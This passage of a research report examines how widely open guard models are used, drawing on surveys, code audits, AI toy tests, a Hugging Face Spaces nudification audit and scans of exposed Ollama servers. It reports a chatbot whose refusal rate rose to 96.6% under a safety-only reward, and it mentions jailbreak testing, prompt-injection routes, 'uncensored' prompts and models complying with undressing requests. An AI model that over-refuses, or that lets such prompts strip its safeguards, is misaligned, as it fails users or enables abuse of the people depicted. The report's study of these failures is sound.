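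There is even less public evidence that ShieldGemma is in use. Featherless hosts the smallest model (*shieldgemma-2b*, 2024). Guardrails AI's *Shield Gemma* packages the same model as a ready-made check for prompts and answers, which developers can add to an application without handling the weights. This shows that a developer tool includes ShieldGemma, but not that a named product uses it to filter its users' messages.

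### Research use

Much of the visible use of both families is in research. *SalamahBench* (2026) used the 8B Qwen3Guard to study how safely language models answer in Arabic, and *The Forgotten Shield* (2026) used it to judge the answers of medical models. Researchers also compare guards with one another, and a Qwen guard had the highest recall in one benchmark of 14 models. In such studies, the guard labels a fixed set of texts with no user waiting for a reply.

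Developers also use guards to train other models. Alibaba used Qwen3Guard to reward a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B, for safe answers. When safety was the only goal, the chatbot's refusal rate on the test prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Alibaba then added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, and a different guard judged 98.1% of the chatbot's answers safe, up from 64.7% before training. Anyone who runs the resulting chatbot benefits from Qwen3Guard, even if their application doesn't include a guard.

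Google DeepMind similarly looked for image descriptions that the first ShieldGemma misclassified and used them to create difficult training pictures for ShieldGemma 2. Alibaba also recommends the generative Qwen3Guard for filtering datasets, which a company might do only once, before training. Many of Qwen3Guard's 1.33 million monthly downloads could be for this kind of work.

### Why so few users have names

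Google can't see what a company does with its own copy of ShieldGemma, because running downloaded weights sends no data back to the developer. Companies also have a reason not to disclose which open guard protects their chatbot, because an attacker who knows can download the same model and test jailbreaks privately until one gets through.

The ShieldGemma entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists no use cases. This is only weak evidence that nobody uses the model, because the OECD relies on users to submit use cases and a small company has little to gain from submitting one.

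Running Llama Guard leaves no public record either, but Cloudflare and Snowflake both named it in their product documentation. If many platforms had built filters on ShieldGemma, some would probably have advertised it too. The absence of such advertising suggests that ShieldGemma reaches fewer deployers through hosted products than Llama Guard does. It reveals little about companies that filter their own chatbots, because they aren't selling the filter and have less reason to advertise it.

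## Small software teams: what surveys and public code show

Surveys and public source code could show how many small teams have integrated a guard model or switched one on, including teams at companies that don't advertise their filters. However, no developer survey seems to measure this directly. Existing surveys cover related topics, such as what teams monitor, and the main studies of open-source code cover other kinds of safeguard.

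### What AI engineers monitor

The closest figure comes from *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), an annual survey by the venture capital firm Amplify Partners, which ran this edition with the software companies Notion and Vercel. The survey received 1,048 responses. About 68% came from people at organisations with fewer than 100 staff, and the largest group (23%) were founders or chief technology officers, so the sample suits a study of small teams.

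Respondents with AI features in production could choose up to three things that they monitor most closely.

| Monitored most closely | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quality of the results | 56% |
| Spending, including token use | 48% |
| Invented or wrong answers | 37% |
| How satisfied users are | 37% |
| Failed calls to tools | 16% |
| Breaches of safety rules or policies | 15% |
| Speed of response | 13% |
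| How well the system finds documents | 13% |
| No AI features in production | 6% |
| No systematic monitoring yet | 5% |

The full question, on Notion's site for the survey, asked what teams monitor "most closely" in production and allowed up to three answers. The 15% who chose safety violations therefore exclude any team that checks for them but mainly watches quality, cost and user satisfaction. The percentages add up to nearly 250, so respondents gave about two and a half answers on average, and at least close to half must have given three. Yaron's chart shortens the question to "What do you monitor in production?", which makes it look as if the other 85% ignore safety violations.

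The 15% is therefore a minimum for safety monitoring among the respondents. Safety is still a low priority, since three times as many people chose cost. The figure covers organisations of every size, but it can't be much higher for small ones. Even if everyone who chose safety worked at an organisation with fewer than 100 people, only about 22% of respondents from such organisations would have chosen it.

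### Monitoring is not the same as running a guard

The share of teams that run an open guard could be higher or lower than 15%. The founder of a homework app might monitor safety violations closely by reading 50 conversations every Friday, but have no guard model. Another company might have set Cloudflare's Guardrails to block violent and sexual content a year ago and not opened the log since. An open guard would be checking all of that company's messages, but its engineers would probably say that they monitor quality and cost.

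Yaron also asked how teams control their AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. The most common answers were human approval (73%) and limits on which tools the agent can use (60%). Amplify Partners calls these "fairly primitive guardrails". They may work well to stop an agent from deleting a database, but they do little to protect someone from a chatbot's harmful answer. The survey did not offer content classifiers as an answer. The closest option, chosen by 32%, was automated tests or evaluations before the agent acts, which could include a guard model.

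Another 15% named security, guardrails or safety as their biggest challenge, behind evaluation (20%), orchestration (18%) and the cost and speed of running models (16%). This result is even harder to interpret. A team whose guard works well would name something else, and a team that names guardrails might have no guard or one that blocks too many harmless messages.

The answers about models help explain why a small team might not run a guard. Nearly all respondents' organisations or projects (94%) use closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, so most teams already get some protection from a provider's safety training. About a third have built their own system for serving models, and 45% have bought one. A team that pays someone else to run its main model may not want to maintain a server for a second model that only checks the first, though it could still use a hosted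 guard.

### Who answers the survey

Yaron's respondents chose to take part, and Amplify describes them as "fairly AI-native". People who follow AI closely are more likely to have heard of guard models, so the sample probably overrepresents careful teams.

A hypothetical example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose there are 1,000 careful teams, 20% of which closely monitor safety, and 4,000 careless teams, 2% of which do. The true share is 5.6%. If one in ten careful teams answers the survey but only one in a hundred careless teams does, the survey result will be about 15%.

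The overall figure could also understate the rate among teams with public chatbots. Some respondents probably build coding tools or software for their own colleagues, which have less need for a filter against hate speech or sexual content, and including them lowers the figure.

Amplify invests in companies that sell to AI engineers, so it benefits from showing that engineers have unsolved problems. But this gives it no obvious reason to understate safety monitoring in particular.

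### Safety scores 8 out of 10

Developers rate safety highly when they don't have to choose between it and other goals. In 2024, the AI Alliance, an association of companies, universities and non-profits, surveyed its members about AI safety practices and received 110 responses. Spisak, Greco and colleagues report that respondents rated safety about 8 out of 10 as a concern for their applications, mainly for legal and regulatory reasons. Better guardrails were among their top requests, after better safety tests and automated red-teaming (using software to attack one's own system to find weaknesses).

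The "other" tools that respondents said they used included IBM's Granite Guardian and homegrown tools, so at least one respondent had used an open guard, though perhaps only for testing. That respondent may have worked at IBM, which led the Alliance's safety work with Meta. Both companies release open guards, so they had an interest in showing demand for them.

The Alliance survey also provides little information about small teams. Start-ups made up 35% of the Alliance's members but no more than about a sixth of the respondents, while roughly half the respondents came from enterprises.

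The 8 out of 10 and the 15% come from surveys of different people, taken about two years apart, and respondents could rate safety highly without giving up anything else. The difference therefore doesn't show that developers care about safety only in theory. A developer who rates safety at 8, cost at 9 and quality at 10 could sincerely give both answers.

Interviews support the view that safety ranks below other goals. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that practitioners put quality and correctness ahead of security, even though 69% of the agents in its survey retrieve confidential data. The study drew on 306 practitioners and 20 detailed case studies, according to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026). About 70% prompted ready-made models instead of training them further.

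### What product managers do

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) asked 303 people in product-management roles which responsible-AI practices they had adopted. The respondents came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys, so they had a reason to answer even if they weren't interested in AI safety.

The most common practice was protecting data privacy (46.9%), followed by training in responsible AI (42.6%). Only 25.4% had audited their AI tools and 14.2% had done adversarial testing or red-teaming, while 19.8% had taken no action. Smith and colleagues didn't ask about filters. Some respondents may also have used chatbots only for their own work, in which case they had nothing to filter.

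Fifteen percent of the AI engineers said they used adversarial testing to evaluate their systems. That is close to Yaron's figure, although the two samples are very different. Teams that don't attack their own chatbot are unlikely to know how much harmful content gets through, with or without a guard.

Smith and colleagues also asked what made responsible use difficult. About 77% of respondents cited a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like, and 46% cited a lack of resources or tools. A free guard can help fill the gap in tools, and one with a built-in hazard taxonomy may also help clarify what responsibility looks like. A team that has never thought about which answers could hurt someone can start with Meta's list for Llama Guard. gpt-oss-safeguard would help such a team less, because it needs a written policy.

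Small companies have an advantage in that the founder of a three-person company can install a guard without asking anyone and has no other team to leave the job to, whereas some of the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed, usually at larger organisations, assumed that another team was dealing with responsible AI.

But a company that small probably has no written AI policy either. Respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of having done adversarial testing, compared with those who reported no policy, principles, incentives or leadership commitment. If 3% of the comparison group had done such testing, 14 times the odds would correspond to about 30%, or ten times the share. The policy may not have caused the difference, since companies that already care about safety are more likely to write one.

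### What studies of open-source code record

Source code could show more directly than surveys whether small teams use guard models. Two groups of researchers have examined popular open-source AI applications in detail, but neither reports how many contain a content filter.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 agent projects, each with at least 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. It focused mainly on limits on what an agent can do. At least 143 projects had approval or authorisation controls, and at least 107 could run actions in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do less damage.

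Dai and colleagues developed their categories by reading a varied subset of the projects and grouping the mechanisms that kept appearing. Content classifiers were not one of the categories, possibly because they were rare in that subset or because the reviewers put them under a broader heading such as policy controls.

About 46% of these projects are coding assistants or tools that automate software engineering. A guard trained to spot hate speech and self-harm would rarely have anything to flag in them, so a low rate of content filtering there would not be alarming.

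Prompt injection, which Meta's Prompt Guard is meant to detect, is a more relevant risk for them. In 45 of the 157 projects, Dai and colleagues found a route by which text from an outside source, such as a web page or file, could lead the agent to take a sensitive action. Only eight of the 157 had tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks, so at least 37 of the 45 had no such tests.

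*Rising Fast, Prone to Risk* (Gomez-Rangel, Vazquez and colleagues, 2025) examined 89 applications with more than 1,000 stars each. It covers their logins, access controls, logging and data collection, but not filters. All 89 can run for a single user, and 52 support only that. Someone who runs a chatbot on their own laptop is its only user, so they have little reason to install a filter.

The 37 applications that support multiple users would be a better place to look for guard models. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues found that two of them had no access control. Developers who leave out a login seem unlikely to have added a guard model, although someone who deploys the application could add one later.

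Counting the public projects that list a guardrail library, such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, as a dependency would be simpler, but it would miss many users of open guards. Developers can load Llama Guard with the general-purpose software they use for any other language model, or call it through a hosting company, without listing a guardrail library. The count would also include abandoned projects and projects that install a library but never use it.

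Product documentation covers some applications whose code is private. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no documented guardrails for 9 of 30 deployed agents. "Guardrails" here means any technical protection against harmful actions, so the other 21 don't necessarily use a classifier. Consumer agents generally came with guardrails, while platforms for building agents left guardrails to their customers. A small team that builds its product on such a platform may therefore have no guard unless it adds one.

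### AI toys and companion apps

Makers of AI toys rarely publish their code, so outside testers have to judge the toys by their responses. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested three toys with voice chatbots, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, using accounts for children aged 6 to 13. The testers asked set questions and talked freely with the toys. All three toys had guardrails around sensitive topics, but the testers rated 27% of the outputs inappropriate for children, including some about self-harm, drugs and unsafe roleplay.

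The testers were looking for problems, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary play. Common Sense Media contrasts its result with a poll in which only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported an inappropriate remark, and concludes that the actual rate is much higher. But the two figures aren't comparable, because the 27% is a share of outputs and the 4% is a share of parents. Parents also don't hear everything, and a third were unsure whether the toy had said something inappropriate.

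The assessment doesn't identify what kind of guardrails the toys had. They could have been a guard model, a hosted moderation service, or instructions telling the main model that it is talking to a child.

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys for its November 2026 report. Two of them, a panda from GoLabs and a bunny from Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. This may mean the toys rely on instructions to the main model, which can lose their effect in a long conversation. A classifier that checks each answer separately should treat the fiftieth answer much like the first. But a weak classifier could produce the same pattern if the testers' questions became harder over time.

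A toy with a working guard could also fail the test. The bunny told a researcher where to find plastic bags around the house, which is dangerous advice for a three-year-old but ordinary for an adult. Llama Guard would probably label that answer safe under its standard categories. To catch it, a toy maker would have to write rules for young children and use a guard that can apply them.

PIRG's tests show that a company can improve. In 2025, FoloToy's Kumma teddy bear held long conversations about sex, and the company suspended sales after PIRG reported this. In 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The toy evidently now has some form of protection, but this could be a guard model, a different main model or better instructions.

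Tests of companion apps have the same limitation. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared Replika and three Character.AI personas with general-purpose chatbots in simulated conversations with vulnerable users. The companion apps produced at least five harmful elements in 77% to 93% of trials, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10% to 23%. According to the study, its data can't show whether the failures came from instructions, training, product design or other controls. Character.AI and Replika are also well-known services, so their results may not apply to a two-person company's companion app.

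A toy maker can apparently access a powerful model without showing that it has any filter. Major AI companies ask toy developers only for an email address and a credit card, according to a PIRG finding that da Costa reports in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Retailers may be stricter. In December 2026, Amazon said that brands selling AI toys must get its approval in advance and meet additional safety and privacy requirements, according to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026). If those requirements include testing the toy's answers, even a careless manufacturer would have a commercial reason to install a filter, though not necessarily an open guard.

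## Hugging Face Spaces: an audit of public demo apps

Anyone can generally read the code of a public Hugging Face Space, whereas toy makers keep theirs private. Spaces are small apps, mostly free demos that let visitors try a model in their browser. There were about 1.5 million in July 2026, and they are one of the few places where outsiders can check the code of live AI apps for filters.

Suppose a student wants to demonstrate a new image-editing model. The student writes a page of code that loads the model and adds boxes for a picture and instructions, then uploads it to Hugging Face, which runs it as a Space. Strangers may be editing photos with it by that evening. The student didn't train the model and earns nothing from the app, but is still its deployer. Companies and universities publish Spaces too, but many authors are individuals who have no safety staff and may never look at what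 visitors request.

### Filters in 3% of the Spaces

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, audited Spaces in the summer of 2026 to see how easily people could use them to make sexual images of others without their consent (Bouchaud and Semenzin, *Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). On 25 June, the auditors collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 generative tasks. They kept those that produce images or video and used a language model, GLM-5.2, to check each one's source code for moderation of inputs or outputs.

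Only 3% of the audited Spaces showed evidence of output moderation, and none moderated the visitor's prompt or uploaded picture. Most of the Spaces with an output filter used the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator from 2022. In Bouchaud and Semenzin's example, the Space generates an image, runs the checker, and shows either the image or a message asking the visitor to try another idea.

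This is enforcement, and better evidence of it than most public code provides, because Hugging Face runs the same code that the auditors read.

### How far off the 3% could be

Bouchaud and Semenzin don't say how many Spaces they reviewed. In a letter to Hugging Face, Senator Margaret Hassan puts the number at nearly 500 (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026). At that count, 3% would be about 15 Spaces, too few to say much about which authors add filters. The missing count makes the percentage harder to check but doesn't bias it.

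GLM-5.2 may have misread some of the code. Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge this but give no error rate for the step. If the model missed filters, the true share is higher than 3%. The absence of input filters is a little suspicious, since a list of banned words takes only a few lines of code. But for the true share of output filters to be 10%, GLM-5.2 would have had to miss about 35 of 50 filters. Even a low rate of false positives would matter, because filters are so rare. If GLM-5.2 wrongly found a filter in just 1% of the unmoderated Spaces, about five of the 15 it reported would be errors.

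Some filters wouldn't appear in a Space's code. A Space can send each request to another company's image service, which may refuse it or check the result on its own servers. The software that loads a model can also load a filter that the author's code doesn't mention. In both cases 3% would understate protection, though a filter inside a company's service may well be private, so it wouldn't necessarily add to the use of open guards.

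Selecting Spaces by likes could have biased the figure in either direction. Popular Spaces are more likely to come from companies and experienced developers, who may be more careful than the average author, so the share among all 1.5 million could be even lower. But visitors may also like a Space because it doesn't refuse anything, which would push filtered Spaces down the ranking. The audit also left out private and gated Spaces, whose authors may be more cautious. The sample is therefore probably a better guide to the Spaces visitors use than to what a typical author does.

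The 3% also combines every kind of image and video Space, and Bouchaud and Semenzin don't give separate figures. A filter matters much more in a tool that edits photos of people than in one that draws landscapes.

Correcting for all these problems could plausibly double or triple the figure, but it is much less likely to reveal filters in most of the Spaces.

### Seven of nine models complied

Missing filters would matter less if the models themselves refused harmful requests. The auditors therefore tested nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and asked it in plain words to undress the person. Seven complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

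Nine is a small sample, but the auditors used one request and no jailbreaks, so the two models that refused might have complied with a more determined user. Bouchaud and Semenzin write that they prompted the models, although press reports, including Stan's, describe a test of nine tools or Spaces. Some of the Spaces may therefore have had a filter around the model. Still, the result makes it unlikely that many Space authors left out a filter because their model was already safe.

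The problem extends to mobile apps. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) audited apps that have ordinary uses but can also create sexual images of real people. Apple and Google have begun to remove apps that advertise undressing, but a general-purpose editor can have the same capability without advertising it.

### What visitors asked for

For the third test, the auditors published their own image-editing Spaces and logged what visitors submitted for a week. The Spaces never produced an image and showed every visitor an error message. After removing duplicates, the auditors had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. They classified these with Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and checked a subset by hand.

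The published percentages have different bases, so the table also gives approximate counts, calculated from those percentages.

| Type of request | Published share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising a person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where that person is a woman | 95% of the row above | 622 |
| Sexual and targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
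| Involving a recognisable person, such as a celebrity | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

Most of the rest were ordinary jobs such as removing a background or restoring an old photo. The auditors couldn't tell how many of the people in the pictures were real.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't presented their Spaces as sexual. The share is surely higher on Spaces that advertise undressing, but 73% could easily be too high for ordinary image editors. Someone who wants a background removed will probably go elsewhere after one error, while someone who has asked for a nude may blame the wording and try five more versions, which removing duplicates wouldn't catch. People whose requests were refused on well-known Spaces may also be more likely to end up on a new, obscure one.

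To protect visitors' privacy, the auditors logged no accounts or internet addresses, so they don't know how many people sent the 1,081 requests. It could have been a thousand people, or a few dozen who each sent many.

Even if the true share for a typical image editor were 20%, its author would have good reason to add a filter. The free nudity classifier from Falcons AI could check each finished picture with little compute. It would sometimes block a harmless beach photo, but that matters little for a free demo. Neither the compute nor the occasional mistake seems to explain why there are so few filters. Authors may not know what visitors are doing, or may not consider it their responsibility. A few clearly want the traffic, since they publish Spaces made specifically for undressing people.

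### A filter that came with the model

Some deployers once ran the Stable Diffusion safety checker without having made any decision about safety. Stability AI and its academic partners released the checker with Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Hugging Face's Diffusers library, the standard software for running the model, loaded both and ran the checker on every image unless the deployer chose otherwise. Someone who copied the sample code into a demo therefore got an output filter, perhaps without realising it.

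The checker uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers, so that a picture and a phrase with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter stores one list, $c_i$, for each of a small set of mostly sexual concepts. It computes the list $v$ for the new image and flags the image if, for any concept,

$$\cos(v, c_i) > t_i$$

where the cosine measures how closely the two lists match and $t_i$ is the threshold for that concept. The software then replaces a flagged image with a black one. The makers distributed the concepts as numbers without their names, so a deployer couldn't read the policy, and the filter largely ignored violence.

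The default spread the checker widely and probably explains its high download count, because people who downloaded the image generator in the usual way got the checker too. By contrast, users have to turn on the hosted filters from Cloudflare and Snowflake.

Popular programs built around Stable Diffusion left out its safety checker or made it optional. Many people ran the model on their own computers, only for themselves, and found it a nuisance when the checker replaced a harmless picture with a black square. Because the software is open, deployers control every part of it and can remove a filter that is on by default.

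The default also applied only to one generation of models. For Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, Stability AI removed explicit pictures from the training data and didn't include the checker. Later image models from Stability AI and other developers mostly didn't include it either. An author who updated a demo to a newer model could therefore lose the filter without deciding to remove it. This may explain much of the 3%, though the audit doesn't show which of the unfiltered Spaces had a filter before.

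The checker can still screen pictures from newer models, because it looks only at the finished image. It used to be on by default, but for most new Spaces authors now have to add it themselves. Few authors in the audit have done so with newer models.

### Could Hugging Face add a filter itself?

Hugging Face runs the Spaces, so it could in principle restore a default for all of them. Its content policy already bans sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. According to Hassan's letter, which relies on WIRED's reporting, the company acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also reportedly said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked whether the company had tried, and requested answers by 20 August.

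The technical objection has some merit. A Space can run almost any program, so Hugging Face can't assume that each one has a prompt box in the same place or returns images in the same format. Filtering every Space would also use computing power on apps that don't need a filter.

AI Forensics responded with a prototype that tests Spaces by examining their output. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes two checks (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery). One uses open face-recognition software to check whether the output shows the same person as the original picture, and the other checks for nudity. A Space that produces a naked picture of the same person can undress people, whatever its code or description suggests.

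The face check is needed because explicit pictures alone don't prove abuse, as an adult artist may be generating people who don't exist. Someone who runs an ordinary photo editor and wants no nudity at all could use a nudity classifier alone. Bouchaud and Faddoul concede that their method depends on an arbitrary threshold for facial similarity and can miss sexualised pictures of clothed people. It also misses sexual images of celebrities when the visitor uploads no picture to compare.

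Such tests can be automated only if a program can operate the Space. Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 83% of the 55 top trending image-editing Spaces (about 46) use Gradio, a toolkit for building demos that other programs can send requests to. In August, their system found several Spaces that could undress people in images, but they don't report how many or what share of those tested.

The prototype shows that Hugging Face could find many dangerous Spaces and remove them or require their authors to add a filter, but not that the company could check every visitor's request as it comes in, which Hugging Face reportedly called impossible. Regular testing takes fewer resources than live filtering, but it leaves Spaces unchecked between tests, when an author could change one that had passed.

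Removing tools one by one hasn't solved the problem so far. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that the company took down some tools for making deepfake pornography after press investigations in 2025, but many others stayed up. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, November 2026) similarly reports that the company had removed one model that could help with cyberattacks, but many remained. It also mentions NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face, which links the host of these Spaces to a developer of open guards. So far, this only suggests that a default filter might become easier to arrange.

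France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the audit's findings to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

### The EU ban on nudification tools

Authors who offer image editors in the European Union now have a legal reason to add safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to ban certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

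The AI Act calls whoever uses an AI system a "deployer" and whoever puts it on the market or into service a "provider". The student with the image-editing Space is a deployer in the ordinary sense but probably a provider under the Act. The visitor who uploads a photo is closer to the Act's deployer, and breaks the new rule only if they use the system in order to make the banned material.

Providers have broader duties. They may not offer a system intended to make such images. They also may not offer a general-purpose system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. An editor that undresses someone after one plain request would seem to meet the first half of that test, so its legality would depend on its safeguards.

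The regulation doesn't require a guard model. Its list of possible measures includes cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, guardrails on prompts, filters that classify content, and ways to report abuse. Authors could comply by switching to a model that reliably refuses or by adding a filter to their current one. The measures must be in line with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A filter from 2022 might not be enough, especially if the author has never tested it. Providers must also correct misuse they observe or others report, which is difficult for an author who doesn't check a Space after publishing it.

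The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A start-up with a turnover of €500,000 would therefore face a fine of at most €35,000. It is less clear what the cap means for a student with no turnover, or whether a regulator would pursue such a student.

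Enforcement is also uneven. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. The auditors collected the Spaces more than five months before the ban took effect, so the 3% can be a baseline for testing whether the ban leads more authors to add filters.

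## Self-hosted models: a scan of 175,000 exposed Ollama servers

Hugging Face can test or remove a Space, but no company has that power over a model that someone runs on their own computer. Ollama is one of the most widely used programs for running models this way. A user installs it with one command, downloads a model with another, and can then chat with the model or let other software call it. Usually no provider filters messages or bans abusive users, so the only protections are the model's training and whatever the owner adds.

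### How a private server becomes public

Ollama listens for requests on a port, a numbered channel for network traffic. After a standard installation, it accepts requests only from the same computer, so it requires no password. *Run Ollama on Windows Server Without Exposing Your LLMs* (Bertram, 2026) describes someone changing one setting so that a teammate can use the model. Every machine on the office network can then run the models, add new ones or delete them. If the server also has a public internet address and no firewall, anyone on the internet can do the same.

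Some owners expose a server without changing that setting. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that many people install Ollama through Docker, a tool for packaging software, and that the standard Docker command opens the port on every network the machine is connected to. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) warns that Docker routes traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall, so an owner can block the port in ufw and still be running a public server.

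### What the scan found

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched for such servers with Censys, a company that scans the internet. The resulting report, *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, covers 293 days of scanning and 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. About 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations, while 36% of hosts appeared only once.

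SentinelLABS writes that the persistent hosts generate most of the "activity", but "activity" here means sightings by the scanner. A server that answered the scanner every day would count as very active even if it had no users.

The number of servers open at any one time is also far below 175,000. In a separate year-long scan, Xu and colleagues found 152,137 internet addresses in total but only about 13,000 on an average day. Half the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. Some servers probably changed address and were counted more than once.

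Other counts vary with the method. A search that found 1,139 servers in September 2025 found more than 25,000 when insecurestack repeated it in April 2026 (*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*), partly because the search engine had become better at recognising Ollama. The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 on 10 November 2026, according to Cornelißen. Xu and colleagues checked only Ollama's usual port, but an earlier scan, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, found over a quarter of servers on other ports.

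SentinelLABS reports that 48% of hosts advertised tool use, meaning that the model can ask other software to run code or fetch data. SentinelLABS infers that these hosts are connected to such software. That seems too strong, because Ollama lists tool use as a feature of the model, even for gpt-oss-safeguard, so a host can advertise it with nothing connected.

At least 201 hosts ran standard "uncensored" prompts, written to remove the model's safety instructions. That is about 0.1% of all hosts, but SentinelLABS could see only the prompts that servers revealed in their responses. The figure also leaves out anyone running a model already retrained not to refuse, which doesn't need such a prompt.

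### Would a guard fit in memory?

Many of these servers run on modest hardware. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the largest group, on 26% of hosts, and 4-bit formats made up 72% of the compression formats. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits per parameter, so rounding them to 4 bits cuts the memory they need to roughly a quarter:

$$\text{memory in gigabytes} = \frac{\text{parameters in billions} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

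By this formula, an 8B guard takes 4 GB at 4 bits and a 1B guard takes 0.5 GB. The actual files are larger because the usual 4-bit formats store some weights more precisely and average about 5 bits per weight. Llama Guard 3 1B has 1.5 billion parameters despite its name, according to Tinfoil's *Safety-focused model for content filtering and moderation*. The file sizes below come from Hugging Face's *Llama-Guard-3-1B-IMat-GGUF* and, for ShieldGemma, from Ollama. The size for Llama Guard 3 8B is an estimate at 5 bits per parameter.

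| Guard | Parameters | Memory at exactly 4 bits | Size of 4-bit file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1.5B | 0.75 GB | 0.96 GB |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 2.6B | 1.3 GB | 1.7 GB |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8.0B | 4.0 GB | about 5 GB |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 9.2B | 4.6 GB | 5.8 GB |

Suppose the owner has a graphics card with 8 GB of memory and runs an 8B chat model, which takes about 5 GB. Adding Llama Guard 3 8B brings the total to 10 GB. The server would then have to swap the two models in and out for every message, or run part of one on the much slower main processor. With the 1B guard, the total is about 6 GB, which leaves 2 GB for the text the models are processing.

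Limited memory is therefore a good reason not to run an 8B guard on a small machine, but a weak reason to run no guard at all. The owner of such a machine can't run gpt-oss-safeguard, because even the smaller version needs a 16 GB card.

### No count of guards

SentinelLABS doesn't report how many hosts had a guard model installed, and neither do Xu and colleagues or Cornelißen's account of the Rapid7 scan. These hosts should be easy to count, because an open Ollama server lists its models for anyone who asks.

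SentinelLABS ranks models by family, and the five most common are Llama, Qwen2, Gemma2, Qwen3 and Nomic-Bert, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*. This ranking doesn't show guard models separately, because Ollama lists ShieldGemma under Gemma2, and Llama Guard 3 presumably counts as Llama.

Xu and colleagues also rank individual models, and no guard is in their top ten. The tenth, an early Qwen chat model, was on about 6% of servers on an average day, so no single version of a guard can have been on more than that, and the true figure could be far lower. They have released tables of how often each model appeared, which should let someone count the guards without a new scan.

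Even a good count would be hard to interpret, because a server's owner may not have chosen its models. Cornelißen reports that 54.8% of the servers in Rapid7's scan showed signs of activity by strangers, such as models loaded from unfamiliar addresses. Model names can also be misleading. Rapid7 found models named after GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus on 1,190 servers, but these were probably small models that had been renamed.

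An installed guard may also sit unused, since it filters nothing until an application sends it messages. Even a full count of installed guards would therefore measure only the second stage of adoption, downloaded. Conversely, a scan can miss a guard that is in use. A company's chat page might check every message with a guard on another machine before passing it to Ollama, and a scanner that contacts the Ollama server directly would find only the chat model.

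### Nearly a million pulls

Ollama's library counts downloads, or "pulls," for each model. Llama Guard 3 rose from 30,600 pulls in March 2025 (Ollama's *Llama Guard 3* page) to 945,700 in June 2026 (Ollama's page reproducing Meta's *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy*). ShieldGemma rose from 13,100 in February 2025 (Ollama's listing) to 880,300 in June 2026 (Ollama's *shieldgemma:27b-q5_K_M* page). For comparison, IBM's general-purpose Granite 3.3 had 773,500 pulls in November 2025, according to Ollama.

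These totals may overstate how popular guards are with people who run their own models, because ShieldGemma's growth was very uneven. It had 263,700 pulls in February 2026. Two copies of its page from May show 352,300 and 864,400, a gain of about half a million within the month. By the June copy, it had gained only about 16,000 more. An automated system repeatedly downloading the model seems a likelier explanation than half a million new users in May.

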